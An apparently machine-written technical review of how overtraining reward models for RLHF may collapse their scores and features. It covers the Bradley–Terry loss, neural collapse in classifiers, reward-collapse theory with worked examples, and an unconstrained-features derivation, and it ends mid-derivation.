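# Geometric Collapse in Overtrained Reward and Preference Models

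## Reward models, ranking loss and neural collapse

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then use its scores to train another language model, the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training can continue until the reward model ranks almost every comparison in its training set correctly and with great confidence. Image classifiers trained to the equivalent stage settle into a rigid geometric pattern called neural collapse. The network's internal vectors for all pictures of cats converge towards a single point, those for dogs converge towards another, and the points end up evenly spread. Researchers don't yet know whether reward models do something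 similar, or whether this would harm the policy, and very little work addresses these questions directly.

The geometry could matter because the policy is trained on a single score for each response. The reward model computes that score as the dot product of a feature vector, $h$, and a weight vector, $w$, so two responses can differ in score by at most the length of $w$ times the distance between their feature vectors. If training the reward model gives an excellent response and an adequate one nearly the same features, their scores will be nearly equal unless $w$ lengthens to compensate, and the policy will get little signal to favor the excellent one.

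The size of the gap between scores matters as well. In the standard objective, which Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, set out before proposing a variant, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where the second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. A reward gap of 5 pays for a much larger move than a gap of 1. Group-relative methods instead rescale the scores within each prompt's group of responses, so a difference of 0.01 between two responses can count for as much as a difference of 10.

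Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the link in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They changed the training loss so that feature vectors varied less in length, and the policies trained on the resulting reward models matched the reference preferences more closely. But the change also acted on the scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate geometry as the cause.

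### From text to score

An ordinary language model ends in an unembedding matrix, which turns the vector at each position into one number for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model has a single column of weights in that matrix's place. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, write the score as

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the final-layer activation at the last token, and $w$ the reward head. The network also computes a vector at every earlier token, but the standard recipe discards those outputs in training and in use, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. Anything in the text that is to affect the score has to reach that one last vector. And although training works on pairs, the finished model scores one response at a time, a mismatch that *Probing Preference Representations*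 (2025) mentions in passing and that turns out to matter a good deal below.

OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in this way (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022), and the method has changed little since. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, is a typical recent case. It adds a randomly initialised linear head to the open models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, computes the score from the last non-padding token, and trains all the weights for two epochs. Nothing in the architecture limits how large the score can grow.

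Some developers train only a small part of the network. Rane's team froze the language model and trained only a head of about a million parameters, on 8,000 comparisons for three epochs. The language model's own features can collapse only if training updates them, so they couldn't collapse here. The finished model also fit its training data loosely, ranking only 60–61% of in-sample pairs correctly.

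### The Bradley–Terry loss

The usual training loss comes from a model of sporting contests. In the Bradley–Terry model of 1952 each player has a strength, and the difference between two strengths gives the odds that one player beats the other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace how RLHF took it over, with responses as the players and a labeller's choice as the result of the match. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

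$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The quantity inside the brackets is the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Some values:

| Margin | Implied chance that the chosen response wins | Loss | Gradient factor |
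|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The last column is $1-\sigma(m)$, which multiplies the gradient for that pair. It is large when the two scores are close or in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens this effect to a built-in search for hard examples. Beyond a margin of about 3, the loss is approximately $e^{-m}$, so each tenfold cut in loss requires another 2.3 units of margin, and zero loss requires an infinite margin. A model that already ranks every training pair correctly therefore still receives a tiny gradient toward a larger margin on every pair.

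Human labels don't justify margins of that size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, that rate would mean roughly 84% of labellers side with the majority on each pair. A reward model that reproduced those odds would have a margin of about 1.6 and an average loss of about 0.45. Real pairs vary from obvious to nearly a coin toss. Still, on data like these, a training loss near zero suggests the model has fitted individual labels, including ones a second labeller would have reversed.

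Since the loss depends only on differences between scores, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt doesn't change any of the margins for that prompt. Comparisons normally pair responses to the same prompt, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt, and $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+c(x)$ fit the data equally well for any function $c$. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a different prompt about tax scores 1, the scores therefore give no reason to think the poem is better. OpenAI added a bias to the InstructGPT reward model so that human-written demonstrations had a mean score of zero, but this sets a single constant for the whole model and doesn't change the offsets between prompts.

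An offset of this kind is harmless in the penalised objective above, because it raises the expected reward by the same amount whatever the policy outputs. Doubling all the scores, however, doubles every margin, lowers the loss on every correctly ranked pair, and changes how the reward trades off against the KL penalty.

Comparison data are also very sparse. Sun's team contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons. Estimating $N$ separate strengths from random matches would take at least on the order of $N \log N$. Reward modelling can work only because the score is a function of features, so what the network learns from one pair carries over to similar responses. If the features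 stop distinguishing two kinds of response, the scores won't distinguish them in unseen responses either.

Both responses in a pair share the same head, which allows a useful decomposition:

$$\text{margin} = w^\top (h_c - h_r) = \|w\| \, \|h_c - h_r\| \cos\theta,$$

with $\theta$ the angle between the head and the difference of the two feature vectors. Training can raise the margin by lengthening $w$, by moving the two feature vectors apart, or by turning their difference into line with $w$. Hong and colleagues found that the length of $w$ stayed close to its initial value of one in four small Qwen and Llama reward models. The distance between chosen and rejected features meanwhile grew through the single epoch of training that they tracked, and it grew more uneven from pair to pair. That is not what one would expect if features were simply shrinking together. But a larger distance between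 the two members of a pair is compatible with a loss of variety in other directions, because the loss contains no term for the components of $h$ at right angles to $w$. They may shrink or grow without changing any score.

### Neural collapse in classifiers

The classifier pattern is much better documented. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers from three families of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. Training ran for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others, and continued well after the networks classified essentially all the training images correctly. The authors call this last stretch the terminal phase of training. The error is zero by then but the loss is not, so the weights keep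 moving. As they moved, four regularities sharpened in the last-layer features and in the classifier, which has one weight vector per class:

- Variability collapse (NC1): the features of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- Simplex geometry (NC2): once the overall average is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between every pair, and the angles are as wide as possible. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two means tends to $-1/(C-1)$. The technical name for the arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
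- Self-duality (NC3): each class's weight vector lines up with its class mean, up to a common scale.
- Nearest-centre decisions (NC4): the classifier ends up choosing whichever class mean lies closest to the features of the image.

With ten classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/9, so the angle between them is about 96°. With three it is −1/2, and the means sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. With two it is −1, so the means point in opposite directions.

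When "chosen" and "rejected" are treated as two classes, NC2 holds for any network, trained or untrained. The average of the two class means lies halfway between them, so subtracting it always leaves two vectors of equal length pointing in opposite directions. Collapse in the two-class case therefore depends on whether the features of each class contract around their mean and whether the classifier aligns with the line joining the two means.

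A measure of collapse designed for classifiers may not work on a reward model. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how regular a classifier's geometry is by the spread of the cosines between its class weight vectors. One of the paper's datasets, IMDB film reviews, has only two classes, so there is only one cosine and the spread is zero throughout training. A reward head is a single vector, so it has no cosines to measure.

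Papyan and colleagues reported that neural collapse came with benefits. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points across all 21. The networks also became more robust to small adversarial changes to the image. The accuracy gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose learning rates by test error in the last epoch, which favours long training. On ImageNet, two of the three networks got worse, with DenseNet falling from 65.0% to 62.4%. The terminal phase of training therefore does not help every classifier, and finding a similar geometry in a reward model would not by itself show that the reward model was bad.

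### Why reward models may differ

Theorists have since derived the simplex arrangement from simplified optimisation problems, and *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) briefly reviews this work. The derivations assume that each example belongs to a fixed class, such as pictures of cats. A reward model has no such classes, because a response is chosen or rejected only relative to another response.

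A reward model cannot fit rankings of three or more responses if all chosen responses collapse to one point in feature space and all rejected responses to another. If a labeller ranks A over B and B over C, then B is chosen over C but rejected in favour of A, so it would have to be at both points. The ranking also requires three different scores, and two points can give only two. InstructGPT was trained on data of this kind. Its labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and training used all the pairs, which is 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt. A full two-point collapse is compatible with data in which each response appears in only one comparison, which is the usual case according to Sun and colleagues. The format of the data could therefore matter as much as the length of training.

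A reward model also differs from a classifier in having a single output. A classifier's weight vectors can spread over as many as $C-1$ dimensions, and the even spacing of the class means follows that spread. A single reward head has only one weight vector, so there is nothing to space evenly. The freedom to shift each prompt's scores also means that two good responses to different prompts need not share a score, let alone a feature vector.

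The closest analogue to a class may be the difference vector $h_c - h_r$. When the score is a linear function of fixed features, the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on these differences. The analogous collapse would be for all of them to converge to a single vector along $w$. This would be weaker than collapse in a classifier, because the features themselves could still vary widely from prompt to prompt, and it might have little effect on a policy trained on the reward model.

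Training length also differs. The classifiers trained for 300 epochs or more, while the reward models described above trained for one to three, starting from a language model that already had rich features. A large pretrained network may quickly learn to rank a few thousand pairs correctly, but the terminal phase only begins at that point.

### Other meanings of collapse, and three views

Several other phenomena are also called collapse. Mode collapse is a loss of variety in what a generative model produces, such as a policy that answers every request for a joke with the same joke. Preference collapse is a policy's near-total disregard of minority preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can cause it by passing on the starting model's bias, even when the reward model represents human preferences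 perfectly. Model collapse is the deterioration of models trained on text or images that other models generated. These all concern what a generative model produces, whereas reward collapse and feature collapse concern the reward model's scores and internal vectors.

The literature contains three views of what training does to those scores and vectors. The first is that the ranking loss fixes the scores, so that the ranked responses to every prompt end up with the same set of values, which is called reward collapse. The second is that features collapse much as they do in classifiers, shrinking to a few points or to a line along the reward head. The third is that preference training compresses the features almost at once, well before any such collapse, and less severely. For example, Puri and Prakash trained an existing reward model for one more epoch on 1,000 pairs, and the angle between sound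 and harmful answers fell from 27.6° to 3.5°.

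## The view that the ranking loss fixes the scores

A ranking of five short stories has the same form as a ranking of five answers to a factual question, even if the stories range evenly from dull to excellent while three of the answers are right and two are wrong. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that a reward model trained for long enough on rankings will therefore give the stories and the answers the same five scores, which they call reward collapse. It resembles grading on a curve, where the best student in every class gets the top mark and the worst gets the bottom mark, however good the class is. They presented the work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and revised it in October 2025.

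### Why every prompt gets the same scores

Suppose a labeller ranks $n$ responses to each prompt, from $y_1$ (the best) to $y_n$ (the worst). The reward model gives each response a score between 0 and 1, and training maximises

$$\sum_{x}\ \sum_{i<j} U\big(r(x,y_i)-r(x,y_j)\big).$$

The inner sum runs over all pairs of responses to one prompt. The utility $U$ is an increasing function, so a larger margin always gives a higher utility. Setting $U(z)=\log\sigma(z)$ gives the negative of the Bradley–Terry loss.

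Theorem 1 of the paper states that the same scores maximise this objective for every prompt, up to an offset. The objective is a sum with one term per prompt. If the network is flexible enough to give its training responses any scores, it can change one prompt's scores without changing another's, so it maximises the sum by maximising each term separately. Each term is the same function of $n$ scores, and the text of the prompt and responses affects it only through the order of the responses. The scores that are best for the stories are therefore also best for the factual answers.

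The function could still have several maxima, with different prompts settling at different ones. A strictly concave $U$, meaning one whose slope always falls as the margin grows, rules this out. If two sets of scores had different margins and equally high totals, their average would have a higher total than either. So all prompts must share the same margins and can differ only by a constant added to every score for a prompt. When the scores have to lie between 0 and 1, this constant is fixed too, because raising the best response's score to 1 and lowering the worst's to 0 always increases the total. The constant matters only if the limit applies to the spread of scores within a prompt instead of to the scores themselves.

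The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. It assumes that every prompt has a complete, strict ranking of the same number of responses, and that training uses all the pairs with one common utility. It also assumes that the scores are bounded and that training reaches the exact maximum, which Song and colleagues call the interpolating regime. The feature vectors may vary from prompt to prompt in any way that yields the scores the theorem requires.

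### Five responses worked through

The theorem shows that the scores are the same but doesn't give their values. With five responses, the values follow from first-order conditions, which require that no small change to any one score would raise the total. The numbers below were calculated directly from the objective and don't come from the paper.

The best response scores 1, the worst scores 0, and by symmetry the middle one scores 0.5. That leaves the second response, whose score $r_2$ also fixes the fourth at $1-r_2$. The three responses below it push $r_2$ up, and the one above pushes it down:

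$$U'(r_2-r_3)+U'(r_2-r_4)+U'(r_2-r_5)-U'(r_1-r_2).$$

For $U(z)=\log\sigma(z)$, the slope $U'(z)$ is the gradient factor of the Bradley–Terry loss, which is 0.500 at a margin of 0, 0.378 at 0.5 and 0.269 at 1. If $r_2$ has already risen to 1, the expression is 0.378 + 0.269 + 0.269 − 0.500 = 0.415. Because this is positive, the loss would still push $r_2$ up, but 1 is the maximum score. The scores are therefore (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), and the top two responses tie even though the labeller preferred one to the other in every ranking.

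With $U(z)=\log\sigma(4z)$, the slope falls much faster as the margin grows, so comparisons with the three lower responses push $r_2$ up less and the comparison with the top response matters more. These effects balance at $r_2 \approx 0.82$, giving scores of about (1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0). The top two scores separate once the multiplier exceeds about 2, so the choice of scale determines whether the reward model scores the best response above the second best.

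### Large numbers of responses

Song and colleagues also work out what the scores look like when $n$ is very large, for several families of utility. The limits come from the same balance of pushes, and for power and logarithmic utilities they are Beta distributions, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1:

- For $U(z)=z^\gamma$ with $0<\gamma<1$, the scores follow a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(1-\gamma)/2$.
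- For $U(z)=\log z$, both parameters are 1/2.
- For $U(z)=-z^{-\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma<1$, both are $(1+\gamma)/2$. At $\gamma = 1$ and beyond, the scores spread uniformly.

Small parameters mean that most scores crowd near 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$, about 81% of responses score within 0.1 of either end, compared with 41% for the logarithm and 20% under a uniform distribution. The difference comes from how strongly the utility penalizes small margins. The slope of $-1/z$ rises steeply as two scores approach each other, so maximizing this utility keeps neighbouring scores apart. A linear utility has no such effect, and maximizing it gives the better half of the responses a score of 1 and the worse half a score of 0.

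The log-sigmoid behaves differently from the power and logarithmic utilities because its slope at zero is finite. Two responses can tie without incurring an unlimited penalty, and in the limit many do. Song and colleagues show that the distribution has point masses at both 0 and 1, each containing at least a fraction

$$\frac{U'(1)}{U'(0)+U'(1)}$$

of the responses. The bound follows from counting. The response in position $i$ has $n-i$ responses below it, each pushing up with a force of at least $U'(1)$, and $i-1$ above it, each pushing down with a force of at most $U'(0)$. If the first total is bound to exceed the second, the response rises to 1 and stays there. For the ordinary log-sigmoid the bound is 0.269/0.769, or 35% at each end. Solving the balance condition directly gives about 38% at each end, with the remaining 23% or so spread almost evenly in between.

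The table sets the five-response scores, calculated in the same way as above, beside the limits.

| Utility $U(z)$ | Best scores for five responses | Limit for many responses |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 1, 1, anything, 0, 0 | half at 0, half at 1 |
| $\sqrt{z}$ | 1, 0.93, 0.5, 0.07, 0 | Beta(0.25, 0.25) |
| $\log z$ | 1, 0.83, 0.5, 0.17, 0 | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
| $-1/z$ | 1, 0.77, 0.5, 0.23, 0 | uniform |
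| $\log\sigma(z)$ | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | at least 35% at each end |
| $\log\sigma(4z)$ | 1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0 | at least 3.5% at each end |

### The two experiments

In one experiment on real text, Song and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, as a reward model for 10 epochs. They used 128 prompts from the Q&A site StackExchange, each with five ranked responses. They report that the scores for different prompts settled into much the same pattern.

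The training set was very small. Five responses make ten pairs, so there were 1,280 comparisons, and the model saw each response 40 times. The code came from a public project that usually trains the reward model on 100,000 pairs for a single epoch, as described in Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*. The project's loss also uses raw scores, which aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues don't state whether they added a bound, and without one Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to the run. The experiment may well show that scores from different prompts become similar under heavy repetition, but it is a weak test of the specific values the theory predicts.

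The other experiment was synthetic, so the researchers could decide what the right scores were. They trained DeBERTa V3, a text encoder, on 8,192 questions and held out 16 for testing. They ranked answers by length, and an instruction attached to the question set the type of prompt. One instruction asked for an open-ended answer, and the answer lengths were spread out. The other asked for either a short or a long answer, so the lengths fell into two groups. A reward model that tracked length should have produced evenly spread scores in the first case and two clusters in the second.

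When one utility applied to all prompts, the two kinds of prompt ended training with very similar sets of scores, on both the training questions and the held-out ones. The held-out result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only the responses in the training set, and it matters because a policy produces new responses. But 16 questions of the same artificial type are a weak basis for generalising. Length is also unusually easy for a network to learn, so the shift from training to test questions was probably mild.

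### Choosing the utility by prompt

If a common utility is the cause, an obvious remedy is to vary the utility with the type of prompt, as Song and colleagues propose with their prompt-aware utility, $U_x$. They used $-1/z$ for the open-ended prompts, since it favours even spacing, and $z$ for the short-or-long prompts, since it favours two clusters. The proof of Theorem 1 then no longer works, because the function to maximise differs between prompts. In the synthetic task, the scores were more evenly spread for the open-ended prompts and more polarised for the others, as intended, both in training and on the held-out questions.

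This experiment confirms that the choice of utility controls the scores. It can't show that those scores are right for ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose the utility for each type of prompt themselves, and real prompts don't come labeled by type. "Explain how vaccines work" has wrong answers, but its right answers also vary widely in quality, so someone would have to decide which type it is. Utilities such as $\log z$ and $-1/z$ also have no sensible value when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, as it often will early in training, so a practical version has to extend them to negative margins.

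Other researchers have added information to the loss for different reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of preference that annotators recorded. When the model gives a margin of 1, for instance, the loss is 0.313 for a slight preference and 0.940 for a preference three times as strong.

Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, this would be enough to prevent the collapse. For three ranked responses A, B and C, with scores between 0 and 1 and the ordinary log-sigmoid, the best scores without strengths are (1, 0.5, 0) for every prompt. If the annotator strongly prefers A to B but only slightly prefers B to C, with strengths of 3 and 1, the best scores become (1, 0, 0). If the strengths are reversed, they become (1, 1, 0). B now gets the same score as whichever neighbour the annotator thought it resembled.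 The utility no longer has to be chosen by hand, but the annotators have more to do.

A per-comparison scale doesn't help in the same way if it comes from the reward model itself. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) gives each comparison $i$ its own scaling factor, $\tau_i$, to make the relation between reward differences and preferences more flexible. The best value of $\tau_i$ seems to depend only on the reward difference for that pair, whereas the prompt-aware utility uses outside information about the prompt. Once each $\tau_i$ has its best value, the loss is again the same function of the margin for every comparison, so the argument behind Theorem 1 still applies.

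### Bounded scores and near-zero loss

For a reward model trained to near-zero ranking loss, the theory's most important limitation is that it assumes bounded scores. Such a model can't satisfy this assumption with the ordinary log-sigmoid. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, no margin exceeds 1, so the loss on a single pair can't fall below 0.313, and the average for five responses can't fall below 0.45. Song and colleagues' interpolating regime is therefore the point at which the objective is as high as the bound permits, where the loss may still be far from zero.

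Widening the range lowers the floor. Multiplying the margin by 4 inside the log-sigmoid is equivalent to letting scores run from 0 to 4, so the calculation for five responses carries over directly:

| Width of the score range | Best scores, as fractions of the width | Lowest possible average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1, 0.82, 0.5, 0.18, 0 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.03 |

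As the range widens, the ties disappear and the scores approach even spacing. With a wide range, most pairs have large margins and contribute almost nothing to the loss. The remaining loss comes mainly from responses adjacent in rank, and equal gaps keep it lowest. An average loss of 0.01 requires a range of about 15. The prediction that the best responses will tie therefore applies to reward models with a narrow range and a fairly high loss. For models near zero loss, the theory predicts evenly spaced scores for every prompt. That would still be a form of reward collapse, but the harm would come from spreading out the scores of answers to a factual question that should have scored the same.

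Even this milder prediction requires training to reach the exact optimum, and the loss has less and less room to fall as training approaches it. If the four gaps between five ranked responses are 6, 12, 6 and 9, the average loss is only about 0.0005, even though the gaps are far from equal. Any set of large gaps gives a loss nearly as low, so a model can stop at near-zero loss with quite different spacing for different prompts.

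If the scores are unbounded, there is no maximum to reach. If every training response had its own freely adjustable score, gradient descent would still very slowly push the gaps towards equal proportions. But in a real network the responses share weights, and the spacing that training favours depends on where their features lie. The strongest conclusion, that the loss alone determines the scores, requires a limit on their range, which the usual linear reward head doesn't impose.

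### Strict rankings, ties and single pairs

The theorem also depends on the labels being complete, strict rankings. In the earlier factual question, three answers are right and two are wrong. A labeller who has to produce a strict order will put the three right answers in an arbitrary sequence, and with scores between 0 and 1 the best fit is (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), which gives one right answer only 0.5. If the labeller may declare ties, and training leaves out the tied pairs, six comparisons remain, each between a right answer and a wrong one, and the best scores are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0). A prompt with five distinct levels of quality would still get (1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). The two prompts then receive different scores under the same utility because their labels differ in form.

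Disagreement between labellers has a similar effect. If four people compare the same two responses and three prefer the first, the average loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Prompts on which labellers are more evenly split therefore get smaller margins, if the range of scores is wide enough. Reward collapse arises when each comparison has one label and the network can fit every label individually.

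Much preference data has only one pair per prompt, which makes the theorem trivial because the chosen response gets 1 and the rejected one gets 0 for every prompt. The model loses no information about spacing, since a single comparison contains none. Weighting the pair by preference strength doesn't change the best scores. Any harm from training too long on such data must appear in the scores for new responses, which the theorem does not cover.

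### What later work adds

No replication or rebuttal of the reward-collapse experiments appears to have been published from 2024 to 2026. Song and colleagues did not train a policy on a collapsed reward model, so the harm to policies is still an inference, as it was in 2023. Some later measurements are relevant to parts of the argument, but they come from scoring responses outside the training set with reward models that others had already trained.

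The offset between prompts is one such part. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six released reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts, then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separately generated responses. Subtraction does not change the ranking within each prompt, but the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained only on pairwise preferences, the drops were 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points.

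So the prompt averages contained real information about quality, although the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train the model to put it there. This is hard to reconcile with the strict version of reward collapse, in which every prompt gets the same set of scores and there are no differences in average to remove. It is compatible with the version that allows an offset, because the test didn't examine the spacing of scores within a prompt. Comparing that spacing across prompts, on the training responses and at successive epochs, would test Theorem 1 more directly.

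Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained small reward models with an explicit target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, adding this target raised the ratings of the selected responses by 0.118 points, even though it slightly lowered accuracy within prompts, from 76.1% to 75.3%. This supports the premise of the prompt-aware utility, that rankings omit useful information, and suggests that ratings can supply some of it.

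*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (2025) addresses a separate problem that sounds similar, in which a reward model's margins depend too heavily on the responses and too little on the prompt. Such a model might score a polite answer above a blunt one by the same margin whatever the question. Under reward collapse, the model may still use the prompt to rank the responses correctly, but it assigns the same set of scores for every prompt.

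In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested released reward models on a factual question that asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Several names are equally correct because the tournament has singles and doubles events. A model called Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who didn't win a title that year, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

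These scores don't form the two clusters that the question calls for, which is the failure Song and colleagues warned about. They don't match the theory's predictions either, because they aren't tied at the ends of a narrow range and the gaps between them are far from equal. Fame could explain the pattern just as well as training length could. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such differences to spurious or subjective preferences that the model has learned, and they show that accurate ranking doesn't prevent them. In their simplest model of the problem, a reward model that never ranks a worse response above a better one still separates 81% of pairs of equally good responses by more than a tenth of the step between quality levels.

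Their remedy works after training and needs no labels for types of prompt. They run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much each score varies. They use that variation to group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart, and give every response in a group the same reward. The number of groups can differ from prompt to prompt, so a factual question can have two reward levels and a request for a story can have many.

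## The view that features collapse as they do in classifiers

The theorem behind reward collapse constrains the scores but not the features. For the features to collapse too, training would have to remove variation that doesn't affect the ranking loss. In theories of classifiers, weight decay usually does this by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so that variation the loss doesn't sustain fades. A short calculation can show whether the same happens with pairs of responses, but nobody seems to have published one. The results below for pairs and ranked lists are therefore new derivations, while those for classifiers and regression come from the literature.

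### Training the reward head alone

The simplest case is a frozen language model with a trainable linear head. Each comparison then gives one fixed vector, $d = h_c - h_r$, and the head ranks the pair correctly if $w^\top d > 0$. This is the logistic regression on differences described earlier, an interpretation that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces to Böckenholt's 1988 work. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) still trains a linear head on frozen features with this loss, although it compares each preferred response with every rejected response in the batch, not only its own.

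The data are separable if some head ranks every training pair correctly. If there are no more pairs than feature dimensions and the difference vectors are linearly independent, such a head exists for any labels. A model with 4,096 feature dimensions could fit 4,000 pairs labelled by coin toss. With many more pairs, separability depends on the data.

On separable data the loss has no minimum, because doubling a head that ranks every pair correctly always lowers it. The head therefore grows without limit, and the interesting question is which way it points. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent

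$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w^\top d_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$, so the head's direction converges to that of $\hat w$. This is the maximum-margin direction, the one a support vector machine would choose. For a head of a given length, it makes the smallest training margin as large as possible.

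Suppose two pairs have differences (1, 0) and (0, 2). The shortest head that gives both a margin of at least 1 is (1, 0.5), and training turns the head towards that direction from any starting point. Adding a third pair with difference (3, 3) doesn't change this solution, because the same head already gives that pair a margin of 4.5. Adding a pair with difference (−0.5, 2) changes the solution to (1, 0.75), a turn of about 10°, even if that pair is mislabelled. Late in training, only the pairs with the smallest margins still contribute noticeably to the gradient, and in preference data these probably include many close calls and labelling errors.

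The turning is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like $1/t$ but the error in direction only like $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Held-out loss can rise meanwhile, even if no ranking changes, because a lengthening head makes the margin of every misranked held-out pair more negative. The theorem covers plain gradient descent, and they point out that Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, changes the direction that training favours.

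### Letting the features move

Fine-tuning usually changes the features too. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, studied this case in classifiers by ignoring the network beneath the last layer and treating each training example's feature vector as a free variable that gradient descent can move anywhere. This simplification is called the unconstrained features model. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) justifies it on the grounds that modern networks have enough parameters to place their last-layer features almost anywhere.

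Mixon and colleagues ran the unconstrained features model with three classes of three examples each, in 15 dimensions, using squared error and no regularisation. Gradient descent came close to full neural collapse when it started near the origin, and starting nearer brought it closer. A reward model starts from a language model's features, which are far from the origin. The unconstrained features model also covers only the training set, so it makes no prediction about new responses.

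Applied to $N$ comparisons, with a penalty of strength $a$ on the features and one of strength $b$ on the head, the problem is to minimise

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top(h_{c,i}-h_{r,i})}\big)+\frac a2\big(\|h_{c,i}\|^2+\|h_{r,i}\|^2\big)\Big]+\frac b2\|w\|^2 .$$

Hold $w$ fixed for a moment. The two features of a pair appear only in that pair's bracket, and all the brackets are the same function. The function is strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimum, and every pair ends up there. Setting the gradient to zero gives

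$$a\,h_c = \sigma(-m)\,w, \qquad a\,h_r = -\sigma(-m)\,w,$$

where $m$ is the margin. All chosen responses therefore meet at $t\,w$ and all rejected ones at $-t\,w$, with $t=\sigma(-m)/a$. The same step for the head gives $b\,w = \sigma(-m)(h_c-h_r) = 2t\,\sigma(-m)\,w$, and combining the two results yields

$$\sigma(-m) = \sqrt{ab/2}.$$

The left side is the gradient factor from the Bradley–Terry table, and the right side is the penalty added by each unit of margin. When the lengths of the features and head are balanced to minimize the penalty, a margin of $m$ has a total penalty of $m\sqrt{ab/2}$, so each unit adds the same amount. The margin grows until increasing it further would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss. If $ab$ is 1/2 or more, this is already true at a margin of zero, and the features and head shrink to zero.

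With $a=b=0.01$, the margin is 4.94 and $t$ is 0.71. Some other cases:

| $a=b$ | Margin | Distance between the two points | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.25 | 3.20 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 4.94 | 2.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 2.58 | 1.91 | 0.073 |
| 0.71 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

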